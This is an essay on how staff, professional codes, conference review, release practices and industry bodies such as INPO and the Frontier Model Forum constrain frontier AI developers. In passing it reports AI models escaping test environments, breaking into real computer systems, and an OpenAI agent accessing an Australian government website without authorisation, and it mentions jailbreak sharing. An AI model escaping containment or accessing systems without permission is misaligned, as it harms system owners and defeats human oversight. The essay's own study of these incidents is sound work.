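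Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google shares with Amazon, supplies cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. In April 2024 Google employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against it. The National reports that Google fired 28 people. Few of their colleagues had joined them, so Google could dismiss them with little disruption to its work. But HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that Liguori, who later helped to organise staff in London, first learned about Nimbus because of the dismissals.

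In late February 2026, DeepMind and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports nearly 1,000 signatories by March for what seems to be the same letter. OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement anyway, though the staff may have contributed to the agreement's later amendment on domestic surveillance.

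### Why the Maven petition worked and the 2026 petition failed

Project Maven, which Google joined in 2017, used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. In June 2018, about two months after the petition became public, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. According to press accounts of the meeting, she said that the backlash had been terrible for Google. This is better evidence of outside or staff influence than most cases involving AI developers, because the demand has a known date, the change followed soon after, and a senior manager explained it.

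The 2018 Maven protest was much larger than the April 2026 letter, relative to the size of the company. Alphabet had roughly 85,000 employees in 2018, and about 1 in 20 signed. It now has about 190,000, and the 600 who signed the 2026 letter were about 1 in 300. They could have had more influence than their share of the workforce if many of them worked on Gemini, but they would have had to show that they were ready to stop work. In 2018, some employees had already resigned over the Maven contract.

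Google also had less to lose in 2018. Its initial share of the Maven contract was reportedly about $9 million, although managers hoped for much more later, and it could let the contract run out without breaking its word to the Pentagon. By April 2026, a refusal might have exposed Google to the same treatment as Anthropic, and its rivals were ready to take the work. In the terms of p × L > C, C had risen and the staff's threat had weakened.

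Changes inside Google made the second protest harder too. The first petition led Google to publish a set of principles, and for almost seven years staff could accuse managers of breaking them, but the company removed the relevant pledge in 2025. Earlier dismissals had also shown employees that they could lose their jobs if they went beyond signing letters.

The 2018 petition succeeded in stopping Google from taking part in Maven for several years, but it had much less effect on what the military could do. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and according to Computer Weekly, the system has reportedly helped choose targets in the Iran war.

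*Pacing the Frontier* was an attempt to address competition between developers directly. The letter was about how fast the whole industry develops AI, whereas most earlier protests concerned a customer or a chief executive. Clubic reports that the signatories worked at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Slowing down together would hurt each developer much less than slowing down alone, so managers might accept a joint demand from staff at several companies that they would reject from their own staff alone.

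However, no single employer can meet such a demand. Managers at Google and Meta could each truthfully say that they had no power over the other company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September, but he may have had other reasons. The letter would have put more pressure on managers if staff at each company had also promised to take the same action on the same day. Some DeepMind organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their union drive, which would make joint action easier to arrange.

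### Data workers

Developers also depend on many people, usually hired through contractors, to label data and rate models' answers. This work can directly affect safety. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which used the labels to train a filter for harmful text.

That May, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Organisers there have mainly sought better pay, secure contracts and care for the psychological effects of the work. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has helped people who work for Google's contractors. Khalili reports that the union has negotiated agreements on behalf of contract workers, although Alphabet does not recognise it for bargaining.

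Better working conditions could make models safer even if nobody mentions safety in the negotiations. In September 2025 a worker who rated answers from Google's AI told The Guardian that the time allowed for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Suppose raters check 10,000 dangerous answers and wrongly approve 2% of them when they have enough time and 5% when they are rushed. If a union won back the extra time, the developer would train its model on 200 bad approvals instead of 500.

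Data workers know which answers they approve, but seldom know how the developer uses their ratings or what other safeguards it has. They are also much easier to replace than researchers. A developer can move the work to another contractor or country, and may not itself employ the workers who organise. There seems to be no public case of a developer changing how it tests or releases a model because data workers demanded it.

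## Professional codes, refusal and resignation

An AI researcher who objects to a project can refuse the work, resign or warn the public without a union. Doctors and civil engineers who do this can rely on a professional code, and their employer may struggle to find a replacement who will break it. AI researchers have codes too, but nobody loses the right to build AI for ignoring them.

### What makes a code binding

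In the United States, a licensed engineer generally has to approve the plans for a public building or bridge, and a state board can revoke that engineer's licence. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible. The main American engineering code puts public safety above the employer's orders, and it requires engineers to notify the employer and any appropriate authority if a manager overrules their safety judgement and endangers lives.

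Professional rules can also make a refusal more effective. In 2006 a federal judge set conditions for a California execution that required medical staff to take part. Two anaesthetists withdrew on ethical grounds, and the state postponed the execution because the prison could not find another medical professional to meet the court's terms. By contrast, if an AI researcher refuses to work on a model, the developer can give the task to anyone with the skills to do it.

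The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, has a code with some of the same duties. The 2018 version requires members to take extraordinary care over risks from machine learning, and states that they may have to report a danger publicly if their managers ignore it. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but AI developers do not require their staff to belong.

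| | Doctors | Civil engineers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to practise | Required | Required to approve many plans | None |
| Duty above the employer's orders | To the patient | To public safety | Only in voluntary codes |
| Body that can stop someone practising | Medical board | Engineering board | None |
| Standard in negligence cases | Usually the profession's own customs | Varies between courts | No recognised professional standard |

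Even in engineering, most American states exempt many engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so a person can design cars or aircraft without a licence. Frontier developers would probably ask for a similar exemption if a state began to license AI researchers.

### Choi's argument about malpractice

The factor in the last row of the table determines whether a code has any weight in court. When a buyer sues a home inspector for missing a fault, the jury asks whether the inspector took reasonable care, and it may decide that the whole trade's usual checklist is inadequate. In a malpractice case against a doctor, the jury normally asks only whether the doctor followed practices that other doctors accept, a standard lawyers call customary care. A professional code can influence this standard if the code reflects what members of the profession actually do.

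American courts have refused to treat software developers as professionals in this sense. In the leading case, from 1992, a judge listed what they lacked, including a licence, a system of discipline, and a duty to put social responsibility above financial reward. Many people in computing concluded that they needed to acquire these before courts would recognise them as professionals. *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues instead that courts must recognise the profession before its code can carry much weight.

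The argument comes from the law professor Bryan Choi. In his view, courts should apply customary care to work that meets three conditions:

- practitioners have to use their judgement, because the science is uncertain
- some bad outcomes are inevitable for that reason
- society needs the work even when it may go badly

Medicine meets all three, because doctors have to treat patients who may die whatever care they receive. Electricians can also cause serious harm, but experts largely agree on how to wire a house, so a jury can judge the work by ordinary standards. Choi (2020) concluded in *Software as a Profession* that software development is more like medicine, because any complex program is likely to contain faults even after careful testing.

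He is less sure about AI. In *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024), he argues that AI was not yet essential to society, and that AI developers might come to agree on standards more easily than other programmers because they often reuse existing software and data, adjust a small number of settings and measure the errors. He therefore favours strict liability at first, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. As society comes to depend on AI, courts could move to customary care where experts still disagree, and to ordinary reasonable care where they agree.

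Choi's description fits a company adapting an existing model better than it fits a frontier developer. For example, researchers have no settled method for detecting whether a model is concealing its objectives, so a frontier developer needs a lot of judgement to decide when it has tested enough. Businesses also rely on AI more than they did in 2024. Both points strengthen the case for customary care under Choi's test.

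But customary care could also protect bad habits. Suppose every frontier developer tests its models for two weeks, and one model causes harm that a third week of testing would have prevented. Under a reasonable care standard, a jury could decide that two weeks was too short, but under customary care it would have to accept two weeks because that was the profession's practice. A handful of frontier developers could largely set their own customs, whereas doctors' customs come from many thousands of practitioners.

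Jotwell offers a more hopeful view, suggesting that a professional standard would help people who want better design because it would give AI ethics principles legal weight. Sharma (2025), who wants to make AI engineering a full profession, thinks changing the legal standard would achieve little by itself. She argues that AI engineers also need self-governing institutions and a change of culture.

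### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A code might still influence people who face no penalty for breaking it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, all in the United States.

Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers showed about half of them, chosen at random, a short version of the ACM code with a link to the full text, and told them it was the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios in random order, choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. The scenarios covered matters such as collecting users' data, reporting problems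 and being honest with customers. Several came from questions programmers had posted online.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers of students or professionals in any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write software to evade a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

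The students' knowledge of the real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen was willing to write the software, while 12 of the other 44 were. The researchers suggest that showing developers the consequences of similar decisions might work better than a code. But they did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

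The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it measured what people said they would do. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, which may have reduced the difference between the groups. It did not test a code that an employer or licensing board enforces. Earlier studies of codes in other fields had mixed results, several of them positive. NC State (2018) quotes Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, calling a robust, up-to-date code "an admirable thing" for the ACM to maintain.

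### Conference review

AI researchers also follow some customs about what to publish and release. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible harms of their work as well as its benefits. It also sent some papers to ethics reviewers, and reportedly rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

NeurIPS soon weakened the requirement. In 2021 it replaced the compulsory statement with questions on a checklist, and authors could answer "no" if they explained why. ICML, another large conference, later required impact statements but offered a ready-made sentence for authors who thought the consequences of their work needed no special attention. The sentence saves time for someone proving a statistical theorem, but it also lets others avoid thinking about misuse.

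Review may improve individual papers, but it is limited as a check on frontier developers because it usually happens after the researchers have done the work, and a developer can avoid it by not submitting a paper. OpenAI presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS in 2020 with a discussion of how people might misuse it. In 2023 it published its own report on GPT-4 and withheld the model's size and training data for reasons of competition and safety.

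### Staged release and system cards

Staged release is closer to a developer's main decisions. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for spam or fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions. But in August two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, which showed that a developer gains little time if others can repeat its work.

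OpenAI also released GPT-3 gradually, through a service it could monitor, but opened ChatGPT to the public at once in November 2022. Meta gave approved researchers the files for its first Llama model in early 2023. Somebody leaked them within days, and Meta made the next version widely available that summer. Developers still use staged release when they fear a model's abilities, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos to approved organisations. But developers decide for themselves whether to hold a model back, and a rival's release can make waiting less attractive.

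Developers also customarily publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, the tests it underwent and its remaining risks. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed short "model cards" in 2019, partly to show users how a model performed for different groups of people. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how outside testers looked for signs that the model could acquire resources or copy itself. Such details give insurers, customers and journalists something to check, although the developer chooses what to include.

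Some developers have published model cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 that April, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. A late card does little to help a business decide whether to use a model on its first day. A California law that took effect in January 2026 made part of the practice of publishing cards mandatory for the largest developers.

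The effect of these cards is hard to measure. A team that has to publish a bad test result may fix the problem first, but outsiders cannot see what the team would have released without a card. The delays in 2025 show at least that some developers were willing to release a model before telling the public how they had tested it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

When a published document leaves out a problem, the public may learn about it only from current or former staff. A non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them from criticising the company, can stop them from disclosing it.

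In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within a week of the report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares. It also released them from the promise not to criticize the company, except where OpenAI had promised not to criticize them in return.

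The speed of the change is good evidence that publicity caused it, since the terms had been in place for years. The change made it easier for outsiders to learn about OpenAI's tests, though it did not require OpenAI to test any model differently. In the condition p × L > C, the change raised p, the chance of detection.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary protection for whistleblowers was inadequate because it mainly covers illegal acts, while many dangers from AI break no law. They asked developers to:

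- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent body
- allow staff to discuss risks publicly, while protecting trade secrets
- not punish people who go public after other methods fail

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. That July, Anthropic said it would not enforce non-disparagement clauses in some of its old severance agreements against people who raised safety concerns. No frontier developer seems to have publicly accepted all four requests. The second request would have changed the most, because an independent body could examine confidential evidence that an employee could not safely post online.

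### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had the largest audience. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

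Coxon feared that pressure to win would make developers skip checks in future. He did not claim to have seen Anthropic break its own rules. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had worked there for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he at least had no shares in the company that could gain value from a frightening claim about AI.

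Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), gave a similar warning without leaving. He replied publicly that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people.

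Coxon urged researchers who stayed to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, and suggested that rival developers agree to slow down. Amodei called for a slowdown later that month. Coxon's resignation may have added to the pressure, but staff at several developers had already asked for a slowdown in July, and both companies had since disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems.

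The resignations at Google had a more specific cause, the company's April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had first tried to change the terms. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes sending DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal with contract wording and oversight methods. Hassabis passed it to policy staff. Junior employees reviewed it, but Turner never heard back from the senior ones. He learned of the deal from a group chat and left on 9 June.

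René Mayrhofer, who directed security for Android, also resigned. In a letter to colleagues, he described himself as a pacifist and complained that top managers had made the decision without debate, according to Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* reports that he would work until the end of August but immediately stop any AI work that the Pentagon agreement might cover. This is a clear case of refusal, but Google already knew he was leaving and could give the work to others.

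Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of Google's AI deal with the Pentagon, and resigned in October. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that he thought current models were not reliable enough for military use and that Google had little ability to see what the Pentagon did with them. Sofia Liguori, who had worked on routing electricity through power grids, left the same month and later spoke about the union drive at DeepMind. In an interview reported by HR NEWS, she objected to what people were choosing to do with AI, and thought that talk of models turning on humanity distracted from those choices.

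Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google told the BBC it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles, and that staff can raise concerns through dedicated channels without retaliation. The resignations do not appear to have changed the Pentagon agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, finds that staff appeared to have less leverage over the agreement than they had over Project Maven in 2018.

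Google was also losing researchers for other reasons. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several of its top researchers, including a co-leader of Gemini, had joined competing developers, and that Google's next large model was months late. These other departures make it harder for managers to tell how many people left over the Pentagon, unless those who leave publicly say why, as Kirsch did, which their contracts may forbid.

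### DeepMind's lifetime clause

Liguori told the BBC on 21 October that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Kirsch posted the wording from an agreement he had signed in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. He said he had challenged the clause in a formal disclosure in September without result. Staff in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same term. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging system, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel.

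Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" changed the terms for new employees. Neither step gave existing staff a new contract.

| Who | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff | Google said it would not enforce the clause | The clause they signed |
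| Existing staff | Google said it would not enforce the clause after they left | The lifetime clause in their contracts |
| New staff | The ban on criticism ends when they leave | The ban while they work there |

NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current employees wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too. A promise not to enforce the clause is less secure than a new contract without it, because current or future managers may break the promise. British law already makes such a clause void if it would prevent a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. But an employee who thinks a military contract is immoral may have no crime or specific danger to report. Even an employee with a good legal argument may stay silent to avoid the cost of defending a lawsuit.

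Publicity probably led to the promise of 30 October, which came nine days after Kirsch and Liguori spoke out. Its link to the new terms for recruits is less clear, since "recently" could mean before they spoke. As with OpenAI, the change affected what people may say about the company but did not alter its decisions about models and customers.

### Whether resignation removes the most careful people

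Hirschman observed that an organisation's most useful critics tend to leave first, which is also an objection to these resignations. Suppose seven people vote on whether to release a model, and four of them usually want more testing. If one of the four resigns and the company appoints someone keener to release, the vote changes from 4–3 against to 4–3 in favour.

The objection depends on what the person did at the company. Coxon worked on making models more capable, Liguori on power grids and Mayrhofer on the security of phones, so their departures did not obviously weaken the testing of frontier models. The objection applies better to Turner, who researched AI safety, and to Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control future, much more capable AI. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had become less important than products, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

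Turner replies that staying had achieved nothing. He thinks the Pentagon deal was probably the clearest test Google's AI work would ever face, and the staff who objected won no binding terms. He also argues that people make future promises less believable when they publicly promise not to support autonomous weapons, then stay when their employer sells AI without enforceable limits. But he accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Outsiders cannot easily see this kind of influence, so they may underestimate the value of staying.

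A threat to resign can achieve more than a resignation, because the company can still keep the employee by giving in. Turner had lunch with Jeff Dean, then Google DeepMind's chief scientist, hoping Dean would threaten to leave over the deal. Turner guesses that Dean never did, because he thinks a threat from someone so important would have won at least some binding limits. Dean left later in the summer to start a company. Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, notes that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

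People who leave may also continue their work elsewhere. Within weeks of leaving, Leike joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Anthropic gave safety researchers another employer, but it also became a powerful competitor to OpenAI, and Coxon resigned partly because of the race between the two companies. Turner had not joined another developer when he wrote his account.

Licensing AI researchers would weaken the objection that a developer can simply replace anyone who resigns. When a licensed engineer resigns rather than approve an unsafe bridge, the replacement has the same duty and could also lose their licence for approving it. A frontier developer can replace a cautious researcher with someone who has made no commitment to anyone outside the company.

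## Trade associations and voluntary industry agreements

Companies can bind themselves to common rules. If every frontier developer has to run a certain test before releasing a model, none can gain an advantage by skipping it. The rules may come from a trade association or from a single agreement, such as the accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

### Why competitors might bind one another

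Companies in the same industry often share a reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for those who lived near a plant, people did not distinguish between one chemical company and another. (Andrew King, who co-wrote this study, is not the Brayden King who studied boycotts.)

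Suppose each of five AI developers has a 2% chance every year of causing an accident that would cost all five $500 million apiece in lost business. A $20 million test would cut that chance to 1%. A developer that runs the test saves itself 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, so the test is not worth the money. But it also saves each of the other four $5 million. If all five run the test, each saves $25 million and spends $20 million. The table gives one developer's yearly gain or loss.

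| | The other four test | The other four do not |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | Gains $5 million | Loses $15 million |
| It does not test | Gains $20 million | No change |

All five would do better under an agreement to test than if none of them tested. As in the earlier bank example, a shared rule also makes testing cheaper, because a careful developer no longer loses sales to faster rivals.

### Free riding and weak penalties

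The table also shows why such agreements break down. Each developer is $15 million better off if it skips the test, whatever the others do, which economists call a free-rider problem. To prevent this, the association has to make skipping the test cost more than $15 million on average. If it would catch only half of the developers that skip it, the penalty has to exceed $30 million.

Few associations can impose anything like that. They can expel a member, but Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, points out that companies can get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without belonging to it.

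Membership may also attract careless companies. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection and moral hazard alongside free riding. A careless company has more to gain from joining, because membership makes it look like the careful ones, and it may relax once it has joined. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". If a bank or a journalist can no longer tell a careful developer from a careless one, the agreement has weakened the outside pressure that might have made the careless one improve.

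### Competition law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and claiming that the limit protects the public is a poor defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

Courts have reason to be suspicious of voluntary industry agreements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of having held back pollution-reducing equipment since the 1950s by agreeing that no company would introduce it before the others. The companies settled without admitting the accusation.

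The antitrust risk for AI developers depends on what they agree to do. A developer that warns its rivals about a new way to bypass their safeguards can easily defend this, since it does not reduce competition. Agreeing on a shared safety test is riskier, because the largest developers could choose one that a start-up could not afford. An agreement to delay new models for six months comes closest to what the law forbids. King and Lenox note that antitrust law also limits how severely an association can punish members for breaking its rules.

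In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors.

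A waiver could meet some of this objection if it covered only named safety measures and required a government official to attend the companies' meetings. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor similar voluntary agreements between competitors to deal with threats to national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also require the safety measures by law, since companies that each obey a law are not conspiring.

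### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, when public trust in the industry was near its lowest. The association required all of its about 180 members, which produced most American chemicals by volume, to take part. They accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices for pollution, accidents, transport and other matters.

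The codes specified which procedures a company should have, but not how much pollution it should cut. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association did not require outside verification, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but King and Lenox found that it had never done so.

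King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of the toxic chemicals that factories emit, to test whether the programme worked. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of those companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of each size and product type would normally emit, and compared that with the plant's actual emissions. A plant that emitted more than expected scored badly even if it was small. Without this step, the big companies that dominated the programme would have looked dirty because they made more.

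Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme, as were large and well-known companies. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than before the programme began.

King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse. When they allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because that method relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, and the programme may have helped non-members to improve by drawing attention to them. But King and Lenox did not find in any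 version of the analysis that members improved faster.

The codes also covered more than emissions. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that plants in the programme had fewer accidents than similar plants outside it. An accident can kill a company's own workers and destroy its plant, so the company has a reason to follow good safety advice even if nobody enforces it. It has less reason to cut emissions that mainly affect other people.

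An industry spokesman quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that the association had since replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report saying that his research with Lenox played a direct role in the programme's reform. If so, the programme improved partly because outsiders could measure what members did, using data that the government had forced members to publish.

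### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators feared that another accident anywhere could close every plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they would also have to help pay for such an accident.

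Every couple of years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other operators. The team watches people work, interviews them and looks for weaknesses, and INPO then grades the plant. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* quotes a nuclear consultant who says this oversight goes "well beyond" what the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), does.

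INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the operators' chief executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the chief executives met several times a year and had to attend the meeting about plant evaluations. The chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. An executive whose plant does badly has to explain the result to people who run similar plants and will not accept a weak excuse. Keeping the grades private probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from judging the plant or INPO.

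Bad results also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets them. Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

Embarrassment and insurance did not always get nuclear plants to improve. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers did not change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent a damning letter to the plant's owner, whose chairman and president soon left. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and one of these led to a shutdown. Rees called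 the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because the threat of NRC action backed up INPO's pressure on plants.

Rees judged INPO highly successful, but its effect is hard to isolate. Every American nuclear operator joined, so nobody can compare members with similar non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979. Camacho writes in E&E News that the United States has had no nuclear accident since. The country came close in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid despite INPO's inspections.

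Allowing for that uncertainty, INPO had several advantages that Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s or had in a weaker form:

- every operator belonged
- skilled inspectors saw the plants for themselves
- chief executives saw one another's grades
- a bad grade cost money, and leaving could cost a plant its insurance
- a regulator could close a plant that ignored the criticism
- members hardly competed, since most sold electricity in their own areas at regulated prices

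The last of these may be the hardest to copy. A nuclear operator could show a visitor from another company how it ran its plant without losing customers to that company. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies would worry about revealing their technology to competitors. Universal membership may not last even in nuclear power, as Camacho reports that several start-ups are reluctant to join INPO.

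### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association, in July 2023. The Forum later announced that Amazon and Meta were joining. The Forum's *Membership* listed all six companies in June 2025, but the Forum's home page listed only the four founders in August 2026, so it is unclear whether Amazon and Meta still belong. Neither list includes xAI.

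An applicant to the Forum must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a proven commitment to safety, and is willing to contribute to the Forum's work. These conditions determine who may join but do not set a test that a member's next model has to pass.

The Forum publishes issue briefs and technical reports on subjects such as biological risks, cyberattacks and developers' safety policies, and supports outside research through an AI Safety Fund. Its most practical work is an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share:

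- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as a group trying to steal a model
- dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon

Suppose OpenAI finds a jailbreak that also works on Claude. If OpenAI tells Anthropic through the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic can block the jailbreak before criminals find it. OpenAI loses little and can expect a similar warning in return. This kind of arrangement can survive without penalties because each member gains from it, much as chemical companies gained from advice on preventing accidents. But a member has less reason to share a discovery that would embarrass it or reveal what its next model can do.

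In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said that its members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. Its *Progress Update* does not give the frequency of this sharing or an example of a safeguard that a member changed as a result. The Forum also used the material to write guidance on handling prompts that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes, and it planned to try sharing information with developers outside its membership.

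The Forum has little in common with INPO. Its announcements mention no inspections, no grades, no penalty for a member that keeps a problem to itself, and no link to insurance. Its members compete for the same customers, and most developers have no regulator that could close them down on the Forum's advice.

The incidents of 2026 tested voluntary sharing. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped from test environments. There seems to be no public account of the Forum's part in these incidents, though members may have warned one another privately. In a brief published in May, the Forum distinguishes this kind of voluntary exchange from incident reporting, which is a formal duty to notify an authority.

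A warning to other developers would not have helped the people who ran an Australian government website for health statistics, which an OpenAI agent accessed without authorisation in June. Australia's prime minister made the incident public only on 23 September. The Australian government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and its review recommended considering compulsory reporting within a fixed time, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

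### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It includes Meta, which rejects most other forms of coordination. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

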